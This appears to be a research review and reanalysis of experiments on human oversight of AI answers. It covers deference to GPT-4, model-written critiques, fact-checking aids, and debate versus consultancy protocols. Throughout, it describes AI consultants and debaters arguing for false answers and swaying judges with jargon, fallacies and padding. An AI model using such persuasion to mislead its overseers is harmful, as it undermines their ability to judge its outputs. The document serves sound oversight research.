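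Luck alone could produce a standard deviation of about 6 points over 48 questions, so the scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers are consistent with no lasting differences in skill. The scores without AI imply lasting differences of about 10 points. Deference would produce this pattern, since people who always copied GPT-4 would all score 75%. GPT-4's answers could then greatly lower strong researchers' scores and raise weak researchers' scores without changing the average.

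The group was small and the researchers did not randomly assign people to it, so this evidence is only suggestive. With ten people, a 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 8 to 22 points. Even the low end is above the standard deviations of both other groups, so the difference in spread is probably real, though differences in recruitment could explain it.

In a mixed model of the 106 participants' responses, the standard deviation in log-odds was 0.29 between participants and 0.85 between questions. If the typical probability given to the correct answer is 77%, a participant one standard deviation above or below average would give about 82% or 71%. For a question one standard deviation above or below average, the probability would be about 89% or 59%. Responses therefore varied much more between questions than between participants, at least after participants had seen GPT-4's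 answer.

Professional experience in medicine or law made no significant difference either, but the test was weak. Across all the groups, only 16 people had medical experience and 10 had legal experience. The statistical model also estimated an average benefit across all subjects, so including the questions on law and Lojban would have reduced the measured effect of a surgeon's advantage on the surgery questions.

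The conference version keeps the main figures from this study but omits the ten people without AI, and so the evidence of how much individuals varied. It presents the GPT-3.5 study as a preliminary experiment and moves the reanalysis of Bowman's data into the main text. It also makes narrower claims, noting that the confirmation bias might not appear with stronger protocols or with expert judges for whom checking is easier. According to both versions, there was no known published test in which human judges using a protocol did better than human judges who only read a leading model's argument for its own answer.

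### Critiques written by a model

A model can point out flaws in someone else's answer, rather than answer the question itself, and leave the verdict to the overseer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had paid labellers list the flaws in summaries of long passages. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had planted. People who saw eight critiques by a model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. The assisted people didn't seem to accept bad critiques more often, since the labellers who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones to be valid.

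These labellers had the full passage, so they didn't lack knowledge in the way Recchia's participants did, but their instructions were to read only as much of it as they needed. The model had also learned from the same pool of labellers how to write critiques, so it could offer each of them objections that a more careful colleague might have made. Labellers who already read everything closely would probably gain less from the critiques.

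*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested more experienced people. Its contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each code review. OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, still caught many more of the bugs that other contractors had deliberately inserted than they did. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Someone with five years of Python experience can be a non-expert on a particular library, so years of experience may be a poor measure of the knowledge a given item requires.

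Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and included fewer invented ones, because they often deleted its comments. They improved on the model's reviews by filtering its claims, not by finding bugs it had missed. McAleese and colleagues describe their contractors as representative of those who produced ChatGPT's training data and say that some people could surely outperform the models. With these stronger reviewers, the human-model team might also find bugs that the model misses.

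### Raters who improve with practice

A critique can also persuade people of something false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, removing the benefit of involving a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of help have this effect.

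The raters, recruited on Prolific, checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web agreed with trained raters on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while the Prolific raters averaged 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers randomly split the Prolific raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed each group a different part of the fact-checker's work. The table gives accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of these groups.

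| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

Signal detection theory helps explain these results, if agreeing with the fact-checker counts as accepting its answer. The quotations mostly improved raters' skill, which is measured by d′ and rose from about 0.85 to 1.18. Adding the reasoning and verdicts lowered d′ to 0.95, but its main effect was to make raters much more willing to agree, moving the criterion from −0.23 to −0.60. When raters saw a case for each verdict, as in a one-turn debate, their accuracy was 64.9%, which was not significantly different from their accuracy with no help.

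Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of raters. By then, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the low-confidence sentences, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made raters significantly worse. The drop was 0.32 in log-odds, enough to take a rater from 75% to about 69%.

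The researchers attribute the change to practice, but some of it could have come from weaker raters being more likely to stop volunteering. Help that had benefited, or at least not hurt, one set of raters was useless or harmful to a more accurate set from the same pool. Because each person worked with only one kind of help at a time, the comparison doesn't show whether the best raters in the original groups had already stopped benefiting.

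An experiment with bonuses gives weak evidence in the same direction. Some raters could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. The quotations raised these raters' accuracy by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 6 points for raters not offered a bonus. But the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, so it may not have made the raters better.

Practice also makes the paper's main result harder to interpret. Using people's majority vote on the 280 sentences and the fact-checker's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, which rose to 91.3% when people voted with the quotations. However, the unassisted votes came from the start of the project, and the assisted votes came from a later round open to all previous participants. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have raised the later scores, so the quotations may not account for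 the whole 2-point gain.

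## Debate experiments with a few practised judges

Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, and help that had once been useful to them stopped helping. Several debate experiments from 2022 to 2024 also relied on practised overseers. Most of these overseers belonged to small groups whose members each judged twenty or more questions. All of the experiments used QuALITY, the source of Bowman and colleagues' reading questions, and asked judges to choose between the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. The language models they used are now several generations old.

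### Accuracy by condition

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to support each argument with up to three short quotations. The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The pool was large, but they probably averaged about 70 judgements each. Judges had 90 seconds with the whole story and rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations for both answers, and the story with both quotations and arguments.

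*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, added a reply to each argument. One question asked for the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer had bounty hunters in place of the masters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, and the reply was that the story mentions no bounty hunters. The judges were the more accurate half of 32 freelancers. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain.

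Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges and tested both debate and consultancy, with either human experts or GPT-4 making the arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story, but used only language models as debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a copy of the model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive one. Twenty-one people judged 47 questions over four weeks, making 953 judgements in total.

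| Study | Condition | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn (about half the questions) | story for 90 seconds | 68% |
| | story and quotations | 73% |
| | story, quotations and arguments | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns (without abstentions, calculated) | story and quotations | 81% |
| | story, quotations, arguments and replies | 78% |
| Michael and colleagues | human consultancy | 74% |
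| | human debate | 84% |
| | GPT-4 consultancy | 80% |
| | GPT-4 debate | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | question and answers only | 60% |
| | consultancy | 78% |
| | debate | 88% |

In the one-turn study, quotations alone also did better on the remaining questions. The two-turn figures are from the first round, in which the bonuses made answering worthwhile if a judge was at least 60% sure. In the second round, this threshold rose to 75%. Judges then abstained much more often, and those who answered were right 83% of the time with or without the arguments.

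GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did. They were right just 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story as human debaters did and often repeated quotations.

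The 60% baseline in Khan and colleagues' study comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. In half of the sessions, judges could question the debaters or the consultant, which made no difference to accuracy in debates. In another experiment, people judged debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and were less accurate than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 debaters. This fits the team's larger tests with model judges, in which more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate and more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

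### How much the judges differed

Parrish and colleagues observed "a great deal of individual variation" among the Mechanical Turk workers. They compared the accuracy of the 102 workers who had done at least ten tasks in each of the three conditions. Accuracy with the story alone correlated at 0.30 with accuracy when quotations were added, and at 0.43 with accuracy when arguments were added too. The correlation between the last two conditions was 0.15.

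Luck in workers' scores weakens correlations like these. If each worker did between 10 and 25 tasks in each condition, a single lasting skill with a standard deviation of 6 to 9 points would produce correlations of about 0.3, the average of the three. So the best sixth of workers might be at least 6 to 9 points above average, whichever kind of help they had. Oddly, the two most similar conditions had the weakest correlation, but with 102 people each correlation could easily be off by 0.2.

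The accuracy of Michael and colleagues' judges also varied. The two most accurate judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Someone with a true accuracy of 84% would have about a 4% chance of judging 18 debates in a row correctly, so in a group of 19 people these perfect records could be partly luck.

The team's mixed model treats the judges as a random sample and separates luck from skill in each setting. The table converts the model's estimates into percentages.

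| Setting | Sessions | Judge one standard deviation below average | Average judge | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that judging a GPT-4 consultant was a distinct skill that some people had almost perfected and others lacked. A plausible reason is that judges who knew certain tricks had a large advantage over those who didn't. In feedback sessions, judges shared tricks that worked only on GPT-4, such as asking it to summarise the whole story, which could give away the right answer.

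The 76 sessions were split among up to 19 judges, or about four each, which is far too few to measure precisely how much judges differ. Human debate is also the model's reference setting, where judges can vary only in general skill. The other settings can only add to that variation, so the analysis could not have shown that judges differ most in human debates.

Khan and colleagues likewise found that judges varied less in debate than in consultancy, mainly because they varied a lot when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. This would be expected if some judges trust consultants more than others do, but part of the difference is chance. Each judge saw about 23 debates and 23 consultancies, and the consultant argued for the wrong answer in only about 11 of the consultancies. Even if all the judges were equally good, luck would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7 points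 in debates, 8 or 9 in consultancies overall, and 14 in consultancies where the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

### Repeated judgements and the width of the intervals

The four studies took different approaches to the problem of repeated judgements by one person.

The two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues handled differences between judges well by using a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results in one condition with the same judge's results in another. The team found no significant effect of the arguments on accuracy. The reported degrees of freedom imply that 13 judges contributed to the test. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% interval for the average effect would extend at least 6 points either way. The observed effects were about −3 points in the first round and zero in the second.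 These results would be hard to reconcile with a true gain of 10 points but compatible with a gain of 3 points.

For the main comparison in their one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy in each condition without a significance test. Because the workers rotated through all three conditions, differences in their general skill should mostly have cancelled out.

Michael and colleagues first tested their 10-point gain as if all sessions were independent, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 21 points. If different people had judged the debates and the consultancies, the judge variation the team later estimated would widen this to about −2 to 22. Some of the same people judged both, so the correct interval is somewhere in between, and the mixed model accordingly moved the p-value only from 0.04 to 0.0487. The team also found little sign that the choice of story or question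 largely decided the outcome. However, the p-value is so close to 0.05 that a few different verdicts would have made the result non-significant.

Khan and colleagues had the best design for this purpose. Each judge worked under every protocol, and the researchers rotated the questions so that each one also appeared under every protocol. This leaves only luck and variation in how much each judge or question benefits from debate.

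The team reported p-values of 0.001 for the version without judge questions and 0.048 for the version with them. With about 240 judgements per protocol, a test that treated judgements as independent would give these p-values for gains of about 11 and 7 points. The average of these gains is close to the 10 points the team observed, so the published p-values probably assume independence. If gains instead varied with a standard deviation of 10 points between judges and also between questions, the p-values would rise to about 0.02 and 0.1, and the interval for the overall gain would widen from 5–15 points to 3–17. The evidence that debate beat consultancy for these judges would still be fairly good, but the result for the version with judge questions would not be convincing alone.

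### Practice, feedback and calibration

Practice slightly improved the accuracy of the Mechanical Turk workers, who learned after every question whether they had been right. Among those who did at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about 4 points between the first ten tasks and the last ten. The increase was similar in all three conditions, so practice did not make the arguments more useful. Workers who spent more time on each question were no more accurate.

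Khan and colleagues showed their judges the correct answers to 24 easy training questions but gave them no feedback after that, because the researchers wanted to imitate a situation in which nobody has the answers. By the main test, the judges had each made more than 100 further judgements on average. In debates where judges asked no questions, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all the team's experiments with GPT-4 models. This suggests that practice without feedback did little to improve accuracy, though the team was also changing the questions and improving the debaters throughout.

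Members of Michael and colleagues' group discussed their mistakes. They advised one another to ask consultants for the text surrounding a quotation, and to confront a consultant with the best case for the other answer, because a dishonest consultant would try to disprove it and might get caught. They also learned not to believe a consultant just for being responsive. These are skills for judging consultants, so the discussions probably improved the consultancy baseline more than they improved debate.

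More training might have prevented some of the remaining mistakes. In about a third of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. The researchers also attributed 38% of the errors to judges overlooking a clear argument, compared with 25% in Khan and colleagues' study, where the most common problem was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

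#### Confidence

Judges' stated confidence depended partly on what they thought the researchers wanted. In the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges were more confident than the researchers expected, and several said they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the task was to pick a side. The researchers then made judges more willing to abstain by raising the reward for abstaining and assuring them that it would not count against them. Abstentions rose from about 7% to 22% when judges had both arguments and replies.

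Khan and colleagues had the opposite problem when they showed trainees a score designed to reward honest probabilities. Many trainees concluded that they should always report maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score and had everyone complete an hour or two of calibration exercises from the forecasting website Metaculus. In the main test, debate judges were, if anything, underconfident. In debates where judges asked no questions, counting only verdicts with at least 75% confidence would have kept 65% of the test questions and given 94% accuracy on them.

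Michael and colleagues' judges received no such exercises. They were underconfident when they reported moderate confidence but overconfident when they reported the highest confidence. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Khan's judges might have differed because of their calibration training, but they also could not report more than 95% confidence, which limited how overconfident they could appear.

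#### Training a model as the judge

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a report on work at the AI company Anthropic, measures judge learning more cleanly, though the judge was a version of Claude 2 and not a person. Reinforcement learning trained the debaters to persuade the judge, while the judge learned from the correct answers to training questions. Radhakrishnan then tested both on 500 new questions, alongside a "blind" judge that had learned from the same training questions without seeing any debates.

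| Stage of training | Judge who reads the debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Halfway | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| End | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The gap between the two judges grew from 6 points to 11. The blind judge didn't improve, so the other judge's gain can't come from learning which answers tend to be right. Some of it may come from the debaters, whose arguments also improved during training. Experiments with human judges rarely include a blind group that practises for as long. Without one, it is hard to tell whether people are learning to judge debates or learning how the questions work.

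The blind judge's 67% also shows that someone with no information may not score 50%. Khan and colleagues' human judges did better than guessing too, scoring 60%.

Radhakrishnan also found that the judge was much less accurate when one debater was more skilled than the other, though the drop was smaller after training. In experiments with human debaters, a judge's score therefore depends partly on how evenly matched the debaters were. A judge who mostly saw strong liars against weak truth-tellers would look unskilled. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that language models had turned out not to be very good at judging or debating, and that making debate work would probably take a lot of human feedback.

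### Non-programmers judging code

Judges who can't see a story know less than the debaters, but they may still reason just as well. In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to create a larger gap between judges and debaters by asking people who couldn't program to judge questions about code. Judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the output the function would produce. Language models argued for the answers in debates or consultancies, and the judges could use a search engine.

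All five participants had judged debates for Khan and colleagues. The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies on only four questions. The first pilot used fairly easy programming problems with GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder ones with Claude 3 Opus.

The researchers abandoned the project in this form because the models couldn't perform their assigned roles. The models did not argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions, and both sides made too many mistakes on harder ones. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when it detected instructions to mislead anyone, so the researchers had to remove them. The dishonest model made obvious errors even when they gave it a doctored step-by-step record of the program running.

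Judges did so well in consultancies that the researchers concluded they had not created the situation they wanted to study, in which an expert can exploit a layperson's ignorance. They therefore didn't count the project as evidence against debate. An experiment with practised judges can't show much about a protocol if nobody can deceive them.

Each person judged only four sessions in each pilot, too few to show much about individual judges. The judges visited less than one website per session on average, and a reader of the results questioned whether people who search so little represent those who would oversee a very capable system. These five had already spent weeks judging debates about stories, where there was nothing to look up, and they may have kept the habit of not searching.

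Models may no longer have this weakness. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence, language models were about as persuasive arguing for something false as for something true. Falsehoods were relatively less successful with people who were confident of the truth. Those conversations were not about code, but they suggest that the models in a new version of the New York University experiment would be better at lying.

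### Why the first studies found no benefit

The null results of 2022 and the gains of 2023 and 2024 came from the same kind of question. The later judges were selected or experienced, but much else had also changed, so better judges may not explain the difference.

| | One turn, 2022 | Two turns, 2022 | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 online workers who passed a reading test | more accurate half of 32 freelancers | 19, mostly student debaters | 21 of 30, kept for agreement and clear explanations |
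| Debaters | freelance writers | freelance writers | the same 19 people, or GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Turns | 1 | 2 | as many as the judge wanted, 2.7 on average in human debates | 3 |
| Access to the story | all of it, for 90 seconds | all of it, for 5 minutes | quotations only | quotations only |
| Feedback | after every question | bonus shown after every question | after every session | during training only |
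| Main baseline | story and quotations | story and quotations | consultancy | consultancy |
| Gain from debate | about −2 points | −3 and 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |

The two-turn study found no benefit from debate even though its researchers chose judges for their accuracy and gave them regular feedback, which suggests that selection and practice aren't enough to make debate work. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, practice improved results equally in every condition. Experience of competitive debating doesn't seem necessary, since Khan and colleagues hired people for general reasoning ability and got the same gain as Michael and colleagues did with student debaters. The judges could still have contributed, because Irving and Askell's threshold could lie between the 2022 freelancers and the later groups.

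Michael and colleagues offered other explanations. One was that judges in the 2022 studies could search the story themselves and may have paid little attention to the arguments. Another was that debaters in their own study always had to expect another round, which would discourage lying. A third, that their judges could ask questions, looks weaker now because Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy in debates with and without questions.

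The evidence that more turns help is also mixed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was equally accurate after one turn and after two. Radhakrishnan's judge improved on the blind baseline although the debaters never saw each other's arguments. But both judges were models, and the mistakes made by Michael and colleagues' judges who stopped after one round suggest that people may benefit more from a rebuttal.

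Some direct evidence suggests that the debaters matter. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, mostly the same judges gained 10 points from debate when people argued and lost 2 when GPT-4 argued. But with so few sessions, a difference this size would arise by chance about one time in eight. Also, the 2022 writers were not obviously bad. When the researchers rated a sample of the writers' two-turn arguments, the average was above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the replies addressed the argument they were answering.

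The most important difference may be the baseline. The 2022 studies compared debate with the same quotations minus the arguments, while the later ones compared it with consultancy. Debate might well beat consultancy without beating the quotations alone. Khan and colleagues ran a comparison similar to the 2022 one, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The model was much more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments, because free argument helped the dishonest side.

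Among their human judges, too, 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. In the one-turn study, workers who reported reading the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no difference. These results are consistent with judges' accuracy depending mostly on the competing quotations in all of these studies, whoever was judging. To test this, researchers would have to hide the story from both practised and unpractised judges and randomly assign judges within each group to see the quotations with or without the arguments.

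## Debate experiments with hundreds of online participants

Experiments with a few practised judges can show whether debate works for those judges, but they have too few people to show how its effect depends on a judge's beliefs, confidence or experience. Three more recent experiments recruited larger groups online and recorded some of these traits. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had 68 judges but almost 900 sessions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* had 369 judges and Carro and colleagues had 507, each in a single session.

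### Mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The researchers gave each judge claims, from a set of 121, that related to survey questions the judge had answered. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could question them over three rounds. The models could cite web pages the researchers had collected, including misinformation where a side needed it to support its case. Judges could read the arguments but not the pages.

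The paper reports that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 10 points overall, 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures don't measure how much a judge improved during a debate.

| Judges | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate | Reported advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 10 points |
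| Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% | 4.7 points |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The groups' results differ because consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. About half of debate's 15.2-point advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges therefore comes from consultancy lowering their accuracy.

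Debate's 4.7-point advantage for sceptics could easily be due to chance. The paper's text gives p = 0.2, although a figure caption gives p < 0.01, and a simple calculation from the session counts supports the text. The difference between debate's advantage for sceptics and its advantage for mainstream judges isn't statistically significant either (p = 0.13). The debate judges were also a more select group than the consultancy judges, which may have inflated debate's advantage for both groups.

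According to the paper's session counts, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 86% of the time when the consultant was right and 71% of the time when the consultant was wrong. Sceptics agreed 82% and 53% of the time. In signal detection terms, mainstream judges were more inclined to agree (criterion −0.82 against −0.49) and less able to tell when the consultant was right (sensitivity 0.52 against 0.83). So people who doubt vaccines may be harder for an AI adviser to mislead, at least on this subject, and a study that recruited more of them would report a smaller advantage for debate.

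These results also depend on the consultant being wrong about half the time. If judges kept agreeing at the same rates with a consultant who was right nine times in ten, mainstream judges would score 80% and sceptics 78%. Both figures are higher than the same groups' scores with debate.

Surprisingly, the two groups were about equally accurate before they saw any arguments. A general belief often doesn't settle a specific claim. For example, someone who is sure that masks work may not know how homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The study is therefore evidence about people with different outlooks on COVID-19, but weaker evidence about people who start with the wrong answer.

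### False beliefs about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that a false general belief would lead to a wrong specific answer. For example, judges first said whether anyone had achieved a controlled fusion reaction on Earth. They then chose between a statement that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy and a statement that it had never sustained a reaction. Across the human experiments, people's specific answers matched their general beliefs 67% of the time.

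Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy. But the debate judges started 10 points lower, partly because more of them held the false general belief. The debate judges who held it also scored lower at the start than the consultancy judges who held it (20% against 37.5%).

A group that starts with a lower score can appear to improve without learning anything. If everyone ignored the debate and guessed, a group that started at 41% would rise towards 50%. Comparing only the final scores avoids this problem and gives a gap of 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24 (p of roughly 0.25). Comparing the changes gives a gap of 19 points and a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, and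 they describe random assignment to questions but not to protocols.

In two of their other experiments, people read a debate in the same way and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. The table combines those verdicts with the ones from the main condition.

| Condition | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main debate condition | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points |
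| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | +11.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | +3.8 |
| All three (calculated) | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | +10.2 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 |

The headline result is the largest of the three, but the three results differ by no more than chance would explain. Combined, they give a best estimate of about 10 points of improvement, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 16. This is stronger evidence that people improved after reading a debate than the main condition provides alone, but the improvement is probably smaller than that condition suggests. The final accuracy of these 324 people was also about 10 points higher than that of the consultancy judges, but with only 80 people in consultancy, the interval for this difference includes zero.

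In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. The score was close to the 57.6% in the main condition, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so most of the benefit could also have disappeared.

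### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

Both experiments recorded judges' answers before and after each session, so one can calculate how many answers changed from wrong to right under each protocol and how many changed from right to wrong.

| Judges | Wrong answers corrected by debate | Wrong answers corrected by consultancy | Right answers lost in debate | Right answers lost in consultancy |
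|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 43% of 83 | 42% of 83 | 13% of 149 | 36% of 144 |
| COVID-19, sceptical | 46% of 82 | 49% of 90 | 17% of 134 | 25% of 131 |
| Technology, true general belief | 33% of 18 | 53% of 19 | 7% of 29 | 38% of 29 |
| Technology, false general belief | 36% of 36 | 30% of 20 | 22% of 9 | 58% of 12 |

Consultancy corrected about as many wrong answers as debate did. Debate's advantage was that judges were much less likely to abandon a right answer when somebody was defending it. This held in all four groups, although the numbers for the technology questions are small.

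In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges' prior beliefs seem to have made little difference to how often debate corrected a mistake. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers both for judges with a false general belief and for those with a true one. Judges with a false belief gained more from debate (24 points, compared with 8.5) mainly because they had twice as many wrong answers to correct, and they still finished below 50%. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 35 points.

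These rates also allow a fairer comparison between debate and consultancy on the technology questions. If both sets of judges had started at the same accuracy and changed their answers at the observed rates, debate would have come out 10 to 14 points ahead.

The rates imply that a judge's initial accuracy affects two common measures of protocol gain in opposite ways. In the COVID-19 data, debate corrected 45% of wrong answers and lost 15% of right ones, while consultancy corrected 46% and lost 31%. If these rates were the same for everybody, and a is the share of answers that are right at the start, then

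gain over initial answers = 0.45(1 − a) − 0.15a

gain over consultancy = 0.16a − 0.01(1 − a)

| Right at the start | Gain over initial answers | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +33 points | +2 points |
| 63% | +7 | +10 |
| 90% | −9 | +14 |

The rates would surely change over this range, since people who are right 90% of the time presumably have better reasons for their answers and would give up fewer of them. But a study should generally find a large gain over judges' initial answers and a small one over consultancy if the judges are badly misinformed, and the reverse if they are well informed.

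### Persuasive style and speaking order

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested whether a debater can win votes through style alone. Each participant read one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's arguments in one of four styles: padding them with extra words and an extra reason, adding legal or forensic jargon, relying on logical fallacies, or repeatedly returning to the facts in that side's opening speech. Both sides' opening speeches stayed the same.

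The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

The 8.6-point estimate comes from a statistical model that assumes manipulation helps both speakers equally, but the raw percentages suggest it helped the second speaker more. Without manipulation, 71% of participants sided with the first speaker. That share was 50% when the second speaker's arguments were manipulated and 67% when the first speaker's were. Only 72 people read unmanipulated debates, so chance may explain some of this difference. It may also be that the first speaker had already won over most of the people who could be persuaded.

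Average accuracy was about 51% with or without manipulation because the researchers helped the true and false sides equally often, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the effect. In training, however, a dishonest debater might have more reason than an honest one to learn such tricks.

Judges also seemed to favour whoever spoke first. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

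This comparison has a serious flaw because the researchers fixed the speaking order within each story. The accuser of the real culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the effect of order can't be separated from differences between the stories. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the four. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the accuser of the real culprit spoke first in the two easiest stories.

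An order effect is still plausible. Participants favoured the first speaker by about two to one or more in three stories and split almost evenly in the fourth. To confirm the effect, researchers would need to show the same debate in both orders, each to different people. Carro and colleagues prepared two versions of each debate for this reason.

### Self-reported expertise

The participants in the detective-story experiment also rated their experience of judging debates, their experience of taking part in them, their familiarity with detective stories and mystery puzzles, and their familiarity with biases and rhetoric. Higher self-ratings on these measures didn't reliably go with higher accuracy. Those who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they didn't. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and with this many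 comparisons it may be due to chance.

Expertise offered no consistent protection against manipulation either. Familiarity with a debater's style made no difference to how often people sided with that debater. The odds ratio was 1.00 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.14), so a large benefit from such familiarity is unlikely.

Few participants noticed the manipulation. Asked after their verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some bias in the arguments, but so did 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, or they may have been quicker to call that side biased because they had already decided it was wrong.

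People's written explanations have the same problem. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this difference comes from *The Diamond Necklace*, in which marks from high heels in a carpet pointed to the thief. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 others. Anyone who suspected the woman in heels had an obvious reason to mention the marks, so the explanation may reflect the verdict more than how the person reached it. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

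#### Why these measures could miss real skill

Self-ratings of experience are a poor substitute for a test of skill. People mean different things by "very" experienced, and someone may have judged many debates without learning whether their verdicts were right. Even accurate reports of experience might not help, because someone who knows the name of a fallacy may still miss it in a long speech.

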